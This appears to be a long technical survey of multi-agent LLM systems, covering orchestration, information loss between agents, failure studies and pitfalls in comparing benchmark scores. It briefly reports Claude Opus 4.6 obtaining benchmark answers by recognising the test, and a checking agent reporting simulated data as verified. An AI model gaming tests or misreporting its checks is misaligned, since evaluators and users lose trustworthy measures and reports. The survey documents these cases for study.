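Kimi Team reports the swarm's scores without a token count or price. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could make up to 100 tool calls, so ten subagents could make a thousand on one question. The team also reports that the swarm beat Discard-all with far fewer critical steps, which means the swarm finished sooner, but it may well have done more work in total.

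### Later Kimi models

Moonshot AI has since released K2.6 and, in July 2026, K3. According to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. That is about four times the window in the K2.5 tests, so a single agent can search much longer before it has to discard any of its context. This should reduce the swarm's advantage on questions like BrowseComp's, though accuracy also falls when the context is long.

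Moonshot AI has still kept the feature, and the product's home page, *Kimi AI with K3*, offers Swarm for running tasks in parallel. The swarms may also have grown, since the title of an article from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, *300个Agent组网，万亿参数减负*, mentions a network of 300 agents.

The latest successor is K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and that it had improved especially on tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. A stronger base model improves both the single agent and the swarm, so these gains don't show how much the swarm adds.

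### What OpenAI and Anthropic now build in

Developers can now run parallel subagents without writing the orchestration themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* announced a service that runs agents on the same harness as Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness manages the context, gives the agent its tools and coordinates parallel subagents. A session can last for days, and the agent can save intermediate results. The developer supplies the task and the environment, and OpenAI maintains the rest.

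*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how far its current model can go with very little structure. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The task was mathematics and the agents had no internet access, but the work was organized as it is in web research, with a lead agent dividing it among helpers who carry it out.

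Each agent had a shell, a file editor and its own isolated machine. The agents shared a code repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Anthropic told the lead agent to divide the problem and the helpers to expect work from it, and otherwise let the agents organise themselves. During the run, the harness's only guidance was 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

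The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version of the proof, in September, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days on a platform built for coordinating such projects. The new run used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, 2 billion output tokens would cost $100,000.

The second team also had a better model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from the first attempt, so the thousand agents can't be credited with all of this. Anthropic calls it a toy experiment. But the company's earlier agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating until they moved to the special platform, while this team managed with general-purpose tools.

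When Anthropic ran agents on a single shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so Anthropic gave each of the thousand agents its own machine.

How agents are organized may matter more than how many there are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals. Anthropic's research system and Kimi's swarm both use the first arrangement, in which each subagent gets a task and reports back to the orchestrator.

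Anthropic's advice to its customers has become more cautious. In April 2026, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommended starting with the simplest pattern that could work, because some teams were choosing designs for their sophistication. In October 2026, *Building agents* suggested that many companies should merge subagents back into one main agent.

That advice was based on a comparison of several business deployments. A single agent with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that it loads only when needed, often beat a design with subagents on quality, and was often cheaper and faster. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for customer service and found that they slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. In other companies, each department had built its own subagent, so the system's structure matched the organisation chart rather than the work.

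Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context has grown too long, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Broad web research often meets the first two conditions, while answering a customer's question about a late parcel usually meets none.

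## What agents tell each other and what gets lost

In Anthropic's research system and Kimi's swarm, a subagent's only information about the task is what the orchestrator writes for it, and the orchestrator receives only what the subagent writes back. If the subagent leaves an important finding out of its reply, the orchestrator can't use it, however good the research was.

### Four ways to pass on a finding

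In the earlier example, a team compares the pension rules of twelve countries, with one subagent per country. One subagent finds a pension age of 67 on a ministry's website. Twenty pages later, it reads a news report that parliament has postponed the increase from 65 to 67. The comparison will be wrong unless this news reaches the orchestrator.

Suppose each subagent's full record, including every page it read, is 60,000 tokens long. The costs below are for the orchestrator to read the text once at GPT-6 Astra's list price, and the token counts are invented.

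| Method | The orchestrator reads | Cost | How the postponement could get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 720,000 tokens | $7.20 | The orchestrator overlooks one news report among hundreds of pages |
| Summaries | 3,600 tokens | 4 cents | The subagent writes only "67" |
| Structured fields | 7,200 tokens | 7 cents | No field asks whether the rule is in force |
| Shared folder | Up to 36,000 tokens | Up to 36 cents | The orchestrator never opens the file |

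Sending full transcripts loses no information, but these transcripts would fill more than two-thirds of Astra's context window, and recall gets worse as a window fills. AOrchestra's subagents also scored lower when they inherited the orchestrator's whole history than when the orchestrator selected what they needed.

With summaries, the orchestrator's context grows slowly. *RobotUse* (2026), a robotics paper, writes the rule as

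H(i+1) = H(i) ⊕ (g(i), ρ(h(i)))

H(i) is the main agent's history before it delegates subtask g(i), h(i) is the subagent's own history, ρ turns h(i) into a report, and ⊕ means "append". Only the instruction and the report reach the main history, so the risk of losing information lies entirely in ρ. Ruan and colleagues limit AOrchestra's reviewing model to five to ten bullet points per subagent, and "Pension age found: 67" would be an acceptable one. In *Hermes* (2026), subagents never see the original question, which keeps their contexts small but makes it harder for them to judge which details matter.

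Structured fields can require a subagent to include its evidence. The GAIA prompts in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) require a report with three fields: state, action and evidence. In the action field, the subagent can finish, give up on the current path, or ask for a different task or more resources. The evidence field must quote the relevant tool outputs word for word, without added conclusions, so the orchestrator can read the ministry's own sentence. But the subagent still chooses which outputs to quote. A form with fields for age, contributions and benefits may also have no place for a postponement.

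Agents can keep the full evidence in a shared folder and open only what they need. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes computer-checkable proofs this way. Each subagent starts with instructions, background notes, some files to read and others to edit. Parallel subagents are supposed to edit different files, but this is only a convention, so one can still overwrite another's work. For the pension task, the best arrangement is probably a short summary that links to the saved pages.

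### Does the orchestrator tell each subagent what it needs?

Details also get lost on the way to the subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, using an orchestrator that delegates the coding. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but didn't pass it on in time. Among agents built to review compliance with rules, the affected ones averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44. The true number is probably higher than 29, because a detail that arrived after the code was written counted as a coding error.

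*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tests this step separately. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model must give each role everything it needs and nothing else. It does this twice, once by listing the pieces for each role and once by writing the prompts.

One scenario has a theorist and a coder working on an optimization problem, a reviewer for each, and a dispatcher that runs the process. Only the theory reviewer needs the instructions for reviewing the theory. All four working agents need the rule about reporting back after each turn, but the dispatcher doesn't, because it only receives the reports. Every scenario also includes one distractor, such as advice on naming tags in prompts, which may help the model that writes the prompts but isn't needed by any of the roles.

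Sun and colleagues count a leak each time a piece of information reaches a role that doesn't need it, so sending the distractor to all five agents makes five leaks. The average leakage rate of 217.9% therefore means about 2.2 leaks per scenario. A program checks the written prompts for phrases that distinguish each piece from the others. It counts a required piece as included if at least 70% of its distinctive wording appears, and an unneeded piece as leaked if at least 30% does.

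A model passes a scenario only if it leaks nothing and omits nothing for any role. The 33 models passed an average of 17.2% of scenarios across the two formats. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 42.7%. Claude Fable 5 passed 31.4%.

These scores make the models look worse than they are. When listing pieces, Fable 5 included 95.6% of the required ones, and 96.9% of the pieces it listed were correct, yet it passed only 38.6% of the time. A scenario with five roles and twelve pieces involves 60 yes-or-no decisions. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently, would get all 60 right and pass in only 55% of such scenarios.

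Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. A coder that receives the private tests can write code just to pass them, whereas a pension researcher that receives the layout of the final table wastes a few tokens. Sun and colleagues count both the same way, and they didn't run the subagents to measure how often leaks spoil the work. Omissions are probably the greater danger in research. Models often left out the shared background, which reviewers did not receive in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the topology. Asking three small models to first list what each role needed did not raise their pass rates.

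### CORAL: deciding what to send during the run

An orchestrator can fill in an incomplete instruction later if it can message the subagent again. CORAL, which Ren and colleagues built as an alternative to OWL's fixed routing, gives every agent one tool for sending a message and another for waiting for one. Subagents can write only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator writes each message based on the question and all the messages so far, and no rule sets who acts next or which earlier results to include.

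In one GAIA question, the web agent couldn't find when someone had added a label to a GitHub issue. CORAL's orchestrator told the coding agent to fetch the issue's timeline through GitHub's API instead, and this worked. On other questions, it had the web agent try again with a more precise search. It also handled the incomplete list of *Survivor* winners by stating that every winner needed a birth date.

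In the GAIA comparison, CORAL and OWL used the same base models and nearly the same agent roles. CORAL's 8.5-point lead when both used weaker worker agents could be due to chance, but the token counts from that test fit the idea that messages help agents fix errors. CORAL used slightly more tokens than OWL on simple questions but fewer on questions that took more than 600,000 tokens, where OWL often repeated finished subtasks.

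### Agents that share a directory

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, did without an orchestrator. They gave several identical agents the same task, the same prompt and a shared directory. Each agent has its own context and private working folder. The process goes like this:

1. Each agent claims a numbered slot, writes down its approach and reads the others'. If an agent with a lower number has already taken that approach, it must choose another.
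2. It tries something, measures the result and records the score in a shared log.
3. It posts useful findings with evidence, and also records ideas that failed.
4. It adopts another agent's approach only if that approach has clearly scored better, its own is blocked or time is running out. Even then, it keeps one difference.
5. After three attempts without improvement, it switches to a different kind of approach.

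The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules, controls and goal by playing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do this easily, so Park and colleagues chose the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 to leave room for improvement. Each agent played its own copy of the game with its own limit on actions, and agents that got ahead had to wait for the others to catch up.

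| Number of agents | Independent, at least one solves the game | Sharing a directory | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The team of three thus matched about four times as many independent agents, and the team of five nearly seven times as many. Each agent in a team used more tokens, so measured in output tokens the advantage was 3.8 times for the team of three and 4.9 times for the team of five. The gains came from very few games. The team of five failed every trial on 21 of the 25 games, but it solved the game LP85 in 65% of trials, while a single agent failed in all 64 attempts. A single agent given five times the usual number of actions on LP85 still did worse than the team.

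On a packing problem, agents wrote programs to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. With 60 agents in each group, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 after three hours, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894. Comparing only the best runs is reasonable when the goal is a record, but it doesn't show how a typical team would do.

A message between agents can be useful without containing much. In the winning team's log, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough for a much more thorough search. A third extended the method to also count contact with the walls of the box.

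The compression task was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents had reached 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. Near the end, one agent had a 1,993-byte version, which was larger than the team's best of 1,970. That agent combined its version with a teammate's scoring layer to reach 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then saved the last two bytes by reordering some values.

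Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task needs a series of discoveries, and agent i would take time X(i, j) to make discovery j. The times to finish are

T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ X(i, j)

T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ X(i, j)

If one agent needs 1 hour for the first discovery and 9 for the second, and another needs 8 and 2, each would take 10 hours alone. Together they take 3, because each discovery comes from whichever agent is faster at it. This assumes that agents recognize a discovery at once, can use it freely and then search in different ways, since agents that all copy the same idea search like a single agent.

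### When independent agents do as well or better

Reading and writing notes helps the team only if the budget leaves enough time to use them. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, and in the compression task they led for about the first hour. On LP85, five agents sharing one agent's usual number of actions did worse than the single agent.

Agents also need a reliable way to measure progress. In the games they can see when they complete a level, and the packing program returns a score, but many tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have no such signal. In a task about setting up a mailing list, for example, the available check covers only subscribing, while the final grader also tests announcements and unsubscribing. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the 89 tasks, and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The difference is less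 than two tasks, and the scoring favours the independent pair because either agent's answer can pass, while a user would have to choose one. Park and colleagues treat the result as descriptive evidence from a small trial.

The effect of letting agents search more widely can also be mistaken for a benefit of communication. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, where the two groups used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

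Agents doing web research often get no score, so they have to judge each other's facts. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Messages could therefore add information, which they can't when every agent has the same evidence. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36%. Those other groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because they settled on the option that the shared facts favoured and either didn't mention the decisive fact or didn't insist on it.

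### What goes wrong, and where it starts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the usual reference for failures in agent teams. MAST catalogues 14 kinds of failure, derived from the records of several multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT. The final version covers 1,642 runs.

| Group | Share of failures | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, disobeying the role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
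| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

Withholding information makes up only 0.8% of the failures and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%. These shares may understate how often lost messages cause failures, because the catalogue classifies failures by their visible symptoms. An agent that disobeys the task, for example, may have received the wrong task. The shares also come from systems and models that are now old.

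*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines 95 failed runs to find where the errors began. Nearly all the runs were by Magentic-One or by CaptainAgent, whose manager puts together a team of experts. The first error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave the experts a garbled or different task, so they never saw the real question.

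Wang and colleagues also applied the MAST labels to these runs. "Checking wrongly" fitted 44 of them, but the errors in those runs had begun in five different ways: 16 with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread result and 2 with faulty instructions. A better checker would therefore need different information for each kind of error, such as the source for an invented fact or the user's original question for a garbled handoff.

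In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. So agents often fail to act on information they have already received, and sending fuller messages would not fix that.

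Agents also rarely check what other agents tell them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. It found no agent that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some redid calculations. In the pension team, an orchestrator that behaved this way would accept "67" without opening the ministry's page. In the study, lead agents also reported documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them.

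The findings on where errors began should be read with caution, because Claude annotated the runs and no person has yet checked a sample of its annotations. In 59% of the runs where both were marked, the point where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had identified. Some disagreement is expected, since a wrong assumption can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it.

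Wang and colleagues used a text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, to find that a model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 Magentic-One failures. In 25 of those, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The original human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these runs, most often the web surfer.

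## Why published scores are hard to compare

Published scores measure the whole test set-up as well as the agents. For example, when a content filter stopped Magentic-One's orchestrator, the failure lowered the team's score but was not evidence of how well the orchestrator delegates. Before crediting a higher score to better orchestration, a reader has to check that the two systems used similar amounts of computation and matched in nine other ways.

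| What has to match | How a difference can look like better orchestration |
|---|---|
| Base model | The new team runs on a stronger model. OWL lost nine points when only its workers' model changed. |
| Harness | One harness repeats a model call that fails, and the other submits a blank answer. |
| Tools | The new team has a better search engine, which was worth 14 to 21 points on BrowseComp-Plus. |
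| Test split | One developer uses GAIA's public questions and the other uses the hidden ones. |
| Number of attempts | One score counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. Counting this way raised ReAct from 49.1% to 66.1% on GAIA. |
| Context handling | The team can continue after a context window fills, and the single agent can't. |
| Step limits | Ten subagents get 100 tool calls each, and the single agent gets 100 in total. |
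| Grader | One grader accepts "Bombay" when the answer key has "Mumbai". |
| Date | Between the two tests, someone posted the answers online. |

### One model, two harnesses

The harness alone can change a score greatly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations (compaction).

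| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The widely reported comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result from each harness, but at different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort. Both harnesses ran a single agent. If a developer had tested a single agent with the first harness and a team with the second, readers could have mistaken the whole gap for a benefit of using a team.

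OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about one-sixth.

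ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI has a fair point that identical conditions can still favour some models, since its own models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available. Either harness would work for testing an orchestrator, as long as the orchestrator and the system it is compared with use the same one.

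GAIA scores also depend on the harness. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists results for several models, each run inside two different agents.

| Base model | Higher-scoring agent | Lower-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2%, $122 | 35.8%, $114 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6%, $1,686 | 30.3%, $273 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2%, $73 | 47.9%, $81 |
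| GPT-4.1 | 50.3%, $110 | 49.7%, $74 |

The models are old, but the pattern is still useful. Switching agents changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 28 points and GPT-4.1's by less than one, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the choice of agent. The switch also reversed their ranking, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 14 points ahead in one agent and about 14 behind in the other.

### Tables that combine different tests

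Marie (2026) found in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the tables companies publish with new models often mix the company's own test results with scores copied from elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeats a row of HLE scores from Anthropic's announcement, including the 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, so OpenAI probably didn't test Fable 5.1 under the same conditions as its own model.

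Quoting a competitor's score is fine if the test conditions match, but they often don't. Marie points out that Anthropic reports 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta's table gives the same model 50.3%. Published scores can also change. OpenAI revised five of Astra's scores after launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

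Research papers have the same problem. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter search agent scored 80.5% on BrowseComp. After each run, the model checks its own work and tries again if the check fails. Most of the competing scores in the paper's table come from other developers' reports, under other rules. The researchers ran the base model themselves and it scored 52.0%, but only the Bathys rows use the self-check, so some of the 28.5-point gain may come from the extra attempts. Without the self-check, Bathys scored 75.5% on a sample of 200 questions, which is too small to show how much the retries added. The researchers acknowledge that comparisons are meaningful only when the harness, tools, budgets, retry rules and judge stay the same.

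### Answers that agents can find or remember

The GAIA leaderboard's organizers ask people not to repost the 165 public questions and answers or train models on them, but they can't enforce this. The GAIA scores of AOrchestra and CORAL and those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are all based on these questions.

An agent with web access may find a test's answers online even if its developer never meant it to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical tests and 149 HLE questions from medicine and nearby fields. They distinguished three kinds of leak: a search returns a site that hosts test questions, the agent opens a page with the question but no answer, or it opens a page with both.

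On MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer for about a quarter of the questions. It did so for three of the 149 HLE questions and got all three right. Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated HLE scores by up to 4%, which is probably too high, because three leaked answers can add at most about two percentage points. Their figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no test-hosting site turned up, but those questions may have been harder.

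Finding answers online also doesn't always raise a score much. For 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so there was little room for search to help.

Answers to some BrowseComp questions have leaked into papers and websites. In March 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the test while taking it and obtained the answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) lists this as an AI incident. Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and corrected the scores in the model's *System Card* (2026). The counts below may include ordinary leaks as well as cases where the model identified the test.

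| | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Newly found unintended solutions | 3 of 1,266 (0.24%) | 11 of 1,266 (0.87%) |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| What Anthropic did | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 again, and 8 were right |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

The team's rate was 3.7 times the single agent's. A higher rate is plausible because several agents searching at once have more chances to come across an answer, but with only 14 cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

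The correction barely changed either score and left the team 2.8 points ahead. However, the team got a second try at its 11 questions, while the single agent got no second try at its three. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team would have scored 85.9% and led by 2.2 points.

Models can also answer some questions from memory. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 without tools answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four tries, compared with 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team built on MiniMax M2.5 would therefore start with an advantage over one built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is unrelated to searching.

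The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of models changed. People needed about as much effort on the new questions as on the old ones, so the drop is good evidence that memory had been raising BrowseComp scores.

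### Mistakes in the answer keys

Some benchmark answer keys contain errors, so an agent's correct answer can be marked wrong. HLE has the best-documented errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published research and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis, and released a smaller set of checked questions. The rate for HLE as a whole is probably lower, since the audit of 200 questions found disagreement on an estimated 15.4%. Phan and colleagues had held a public review period to catch errors, but it evidently missed many.

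Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The other 1,832 can't all be counted as wrong answers, because some questions had a mistake only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and others needed expertise that the reviewers lacked.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. The task was to say how often the target accepts the draft's tokens if both are the same model. The answer key listed "less than always" as correct, because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware. In theory the target always accepts them, so a model that reasoned correctly lost the point.

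On the text-only questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40.4% to 48.2%. The order of the seven models in the results table didn't change, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The reviewers, who work at Alibaba, used answers from several leading models to help find and repair errors, so some of the rise may come from the new answer key favouring answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk.

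BrowseComp appears to have fewer errors. *FineVerify* (2026) splits each question into its separate requirements and looks for evidence for each one. It flagged suspicious questions in a sample of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, and human reviewers confirmed 10 errors. The true number could be higher, because they checked only the flagged questions. If the full BrowseComp has a similar error rate, errors may account for more than half of the 8.5 points between GPT-6 Astra's score and 100%.

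Some of these questions have more than one right answer. Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe one that gives rough dates for an actor's birth, marriage and schooling. The answer key lists Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits. They found seven other reference answers with misspellings or equally good variants, such as "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato, and accepted the alternatives in all eight cases. A stricter grader could have lowered their score by up to 0.6 points. While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found that another question treats a book's author and an actor as one person, when they are two people with the same name.

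There is less evidence about GAIA. *OWL* (2025) sorts its system's failures on GAIA by cause and attributes 9.62% of them to ambiguous language or questions. The published percentages are consistent with five failures out of 52, which would be about 3% of the public questions. This figure is rough, because developers have some incentive to blame the test. Some answers may also have gone out of date since 2023, although Mialon and colleagues chose sources they expected to last.

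### Chance on a small test

Even with a perfect answer key and matching conditions, a small test gives an imprecise score. For a system that gets 70% of GAIA's 165 public questions right, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 165) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

A score of 70% on 165 GAIA questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 77%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many questions, or 660, but GAIA has only 466.

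Scores for a single level are much less precise. Only 26 of the public questions are Level 3. On these, Princeton University lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4 at 42.3%, both with high reasoning, a 15-point gap that amounts to four questions.

A system's score can also vary from run to run, and each result on that page comes from one run. Reporting only the best of several runs makes a system look better than it is. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above its true average. The GAIA leaderboard lists only the best run for the benchmark team's own entries, although the GAIA paper gives averages where possible.

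### What makes scores easier to compare

Developers can block websites known to contain answers. For HLE, Anthropic does this and has a model read every transcript for signs that the agent found an answer online. People check the flagged cases, and confirmed ones count as wrong. These measures work only for leaks that somebody notices. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

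A fixed document set such as BrowseComp-Plus is more reliable because no new leaks can enter it, but a model can still answer from memory. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, six models with four tries each answered an average of 26.1% of questions without any documents. Fresh questions avoid this, but models will eventually learn the answers, so researchers have to keep writing new ones.

Hidden answers, like those for GAIA's test set, prevent an agent from finding the official key, but outsiders can't check that key for mistakes. Published run records help with both leaks and errors, because anyone can see which pages an agent opened and why it lost a point. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing these records, but note that commercial research agents usually return only a summary and a list of links.

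Independent leaderboards can test many systems under the same rules. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. More reasoning effort often lowered accuracy, which a developer who tests only the highest setting would miss. On GAIA, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 scored about the same, but their prices differed 23-fold. The leaderboard also offers run records for download. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* likewise compares complete agent systems, including their tools and memory, on both quality and cost.

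Independent testers can still underestimate a system if their harness is poor. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the Princeton team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the team's own agent. It then switched to an agent based on Claude Code and corrected some grading errors, which raised the score so much that the team declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL* page. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard.

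## Single agents and agent teams compared at equal cost

A team can beat a single answer because it makes more model calls or because its agents read each other's work. Only the second reason favors using a team, since a single agent can also make more calls.

### Splitting the gain in two

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a November paper on how to compare teams and single agents fairly, writes a team's gain as a sum:

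p(team) − p(one) = [p(team) − f(B)] + [f(B) − p(one)]

p(team) is the team's accuracy, and p(one) is the accuracy of a single answer. B is the team's budget, and f(B) is the best accuracy that model calls could reach on that budget without reading each other's output. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computation.

Nobody can measure f(B) directly, because it covers every possible way of using the budget without communication. Researchers use a baseline such as self-consistency instead. Since f(B) is at least as high as the score of any baseline that fits the budget, this substitution can only overstate the team's advantage.

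The worked example in *PACE* uses results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for fourteen pairs of model and test. On average, one answer scored 0.670, a vote of five answers scored 0.747, and a debate among five agents scored 0.715. The debate gained 4.5 points over one answer, but the vote gained nearly 8, so the effect of coordination was about −3 points at best. The vote used the debate's own opening answers, so the agents would have scored higher if they had voted before reading each other's work.

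A simple model explains how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a / (a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 75% fall to 72.5%. The model is crude, since an agent is surely more likely to switch when four others disagree with it than when one does.

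### How many answers a debate is worth

To find a fair opponent for a debate, count its tokens. Suppose one independent answer takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of output. A debate with K agents and T rounds, counting the opening answers as the first round, makes KT such calls. In each later round, every agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others have just written. Dividing the total by c + ℓ gives the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens:

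k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

If prompts are as long as answers (r = 0.5), five agents debating for two rounds use the same number of tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 independent answers. A third round raises this to 35 answers. Ten agents debating for two rounds use the equivalent of 65.

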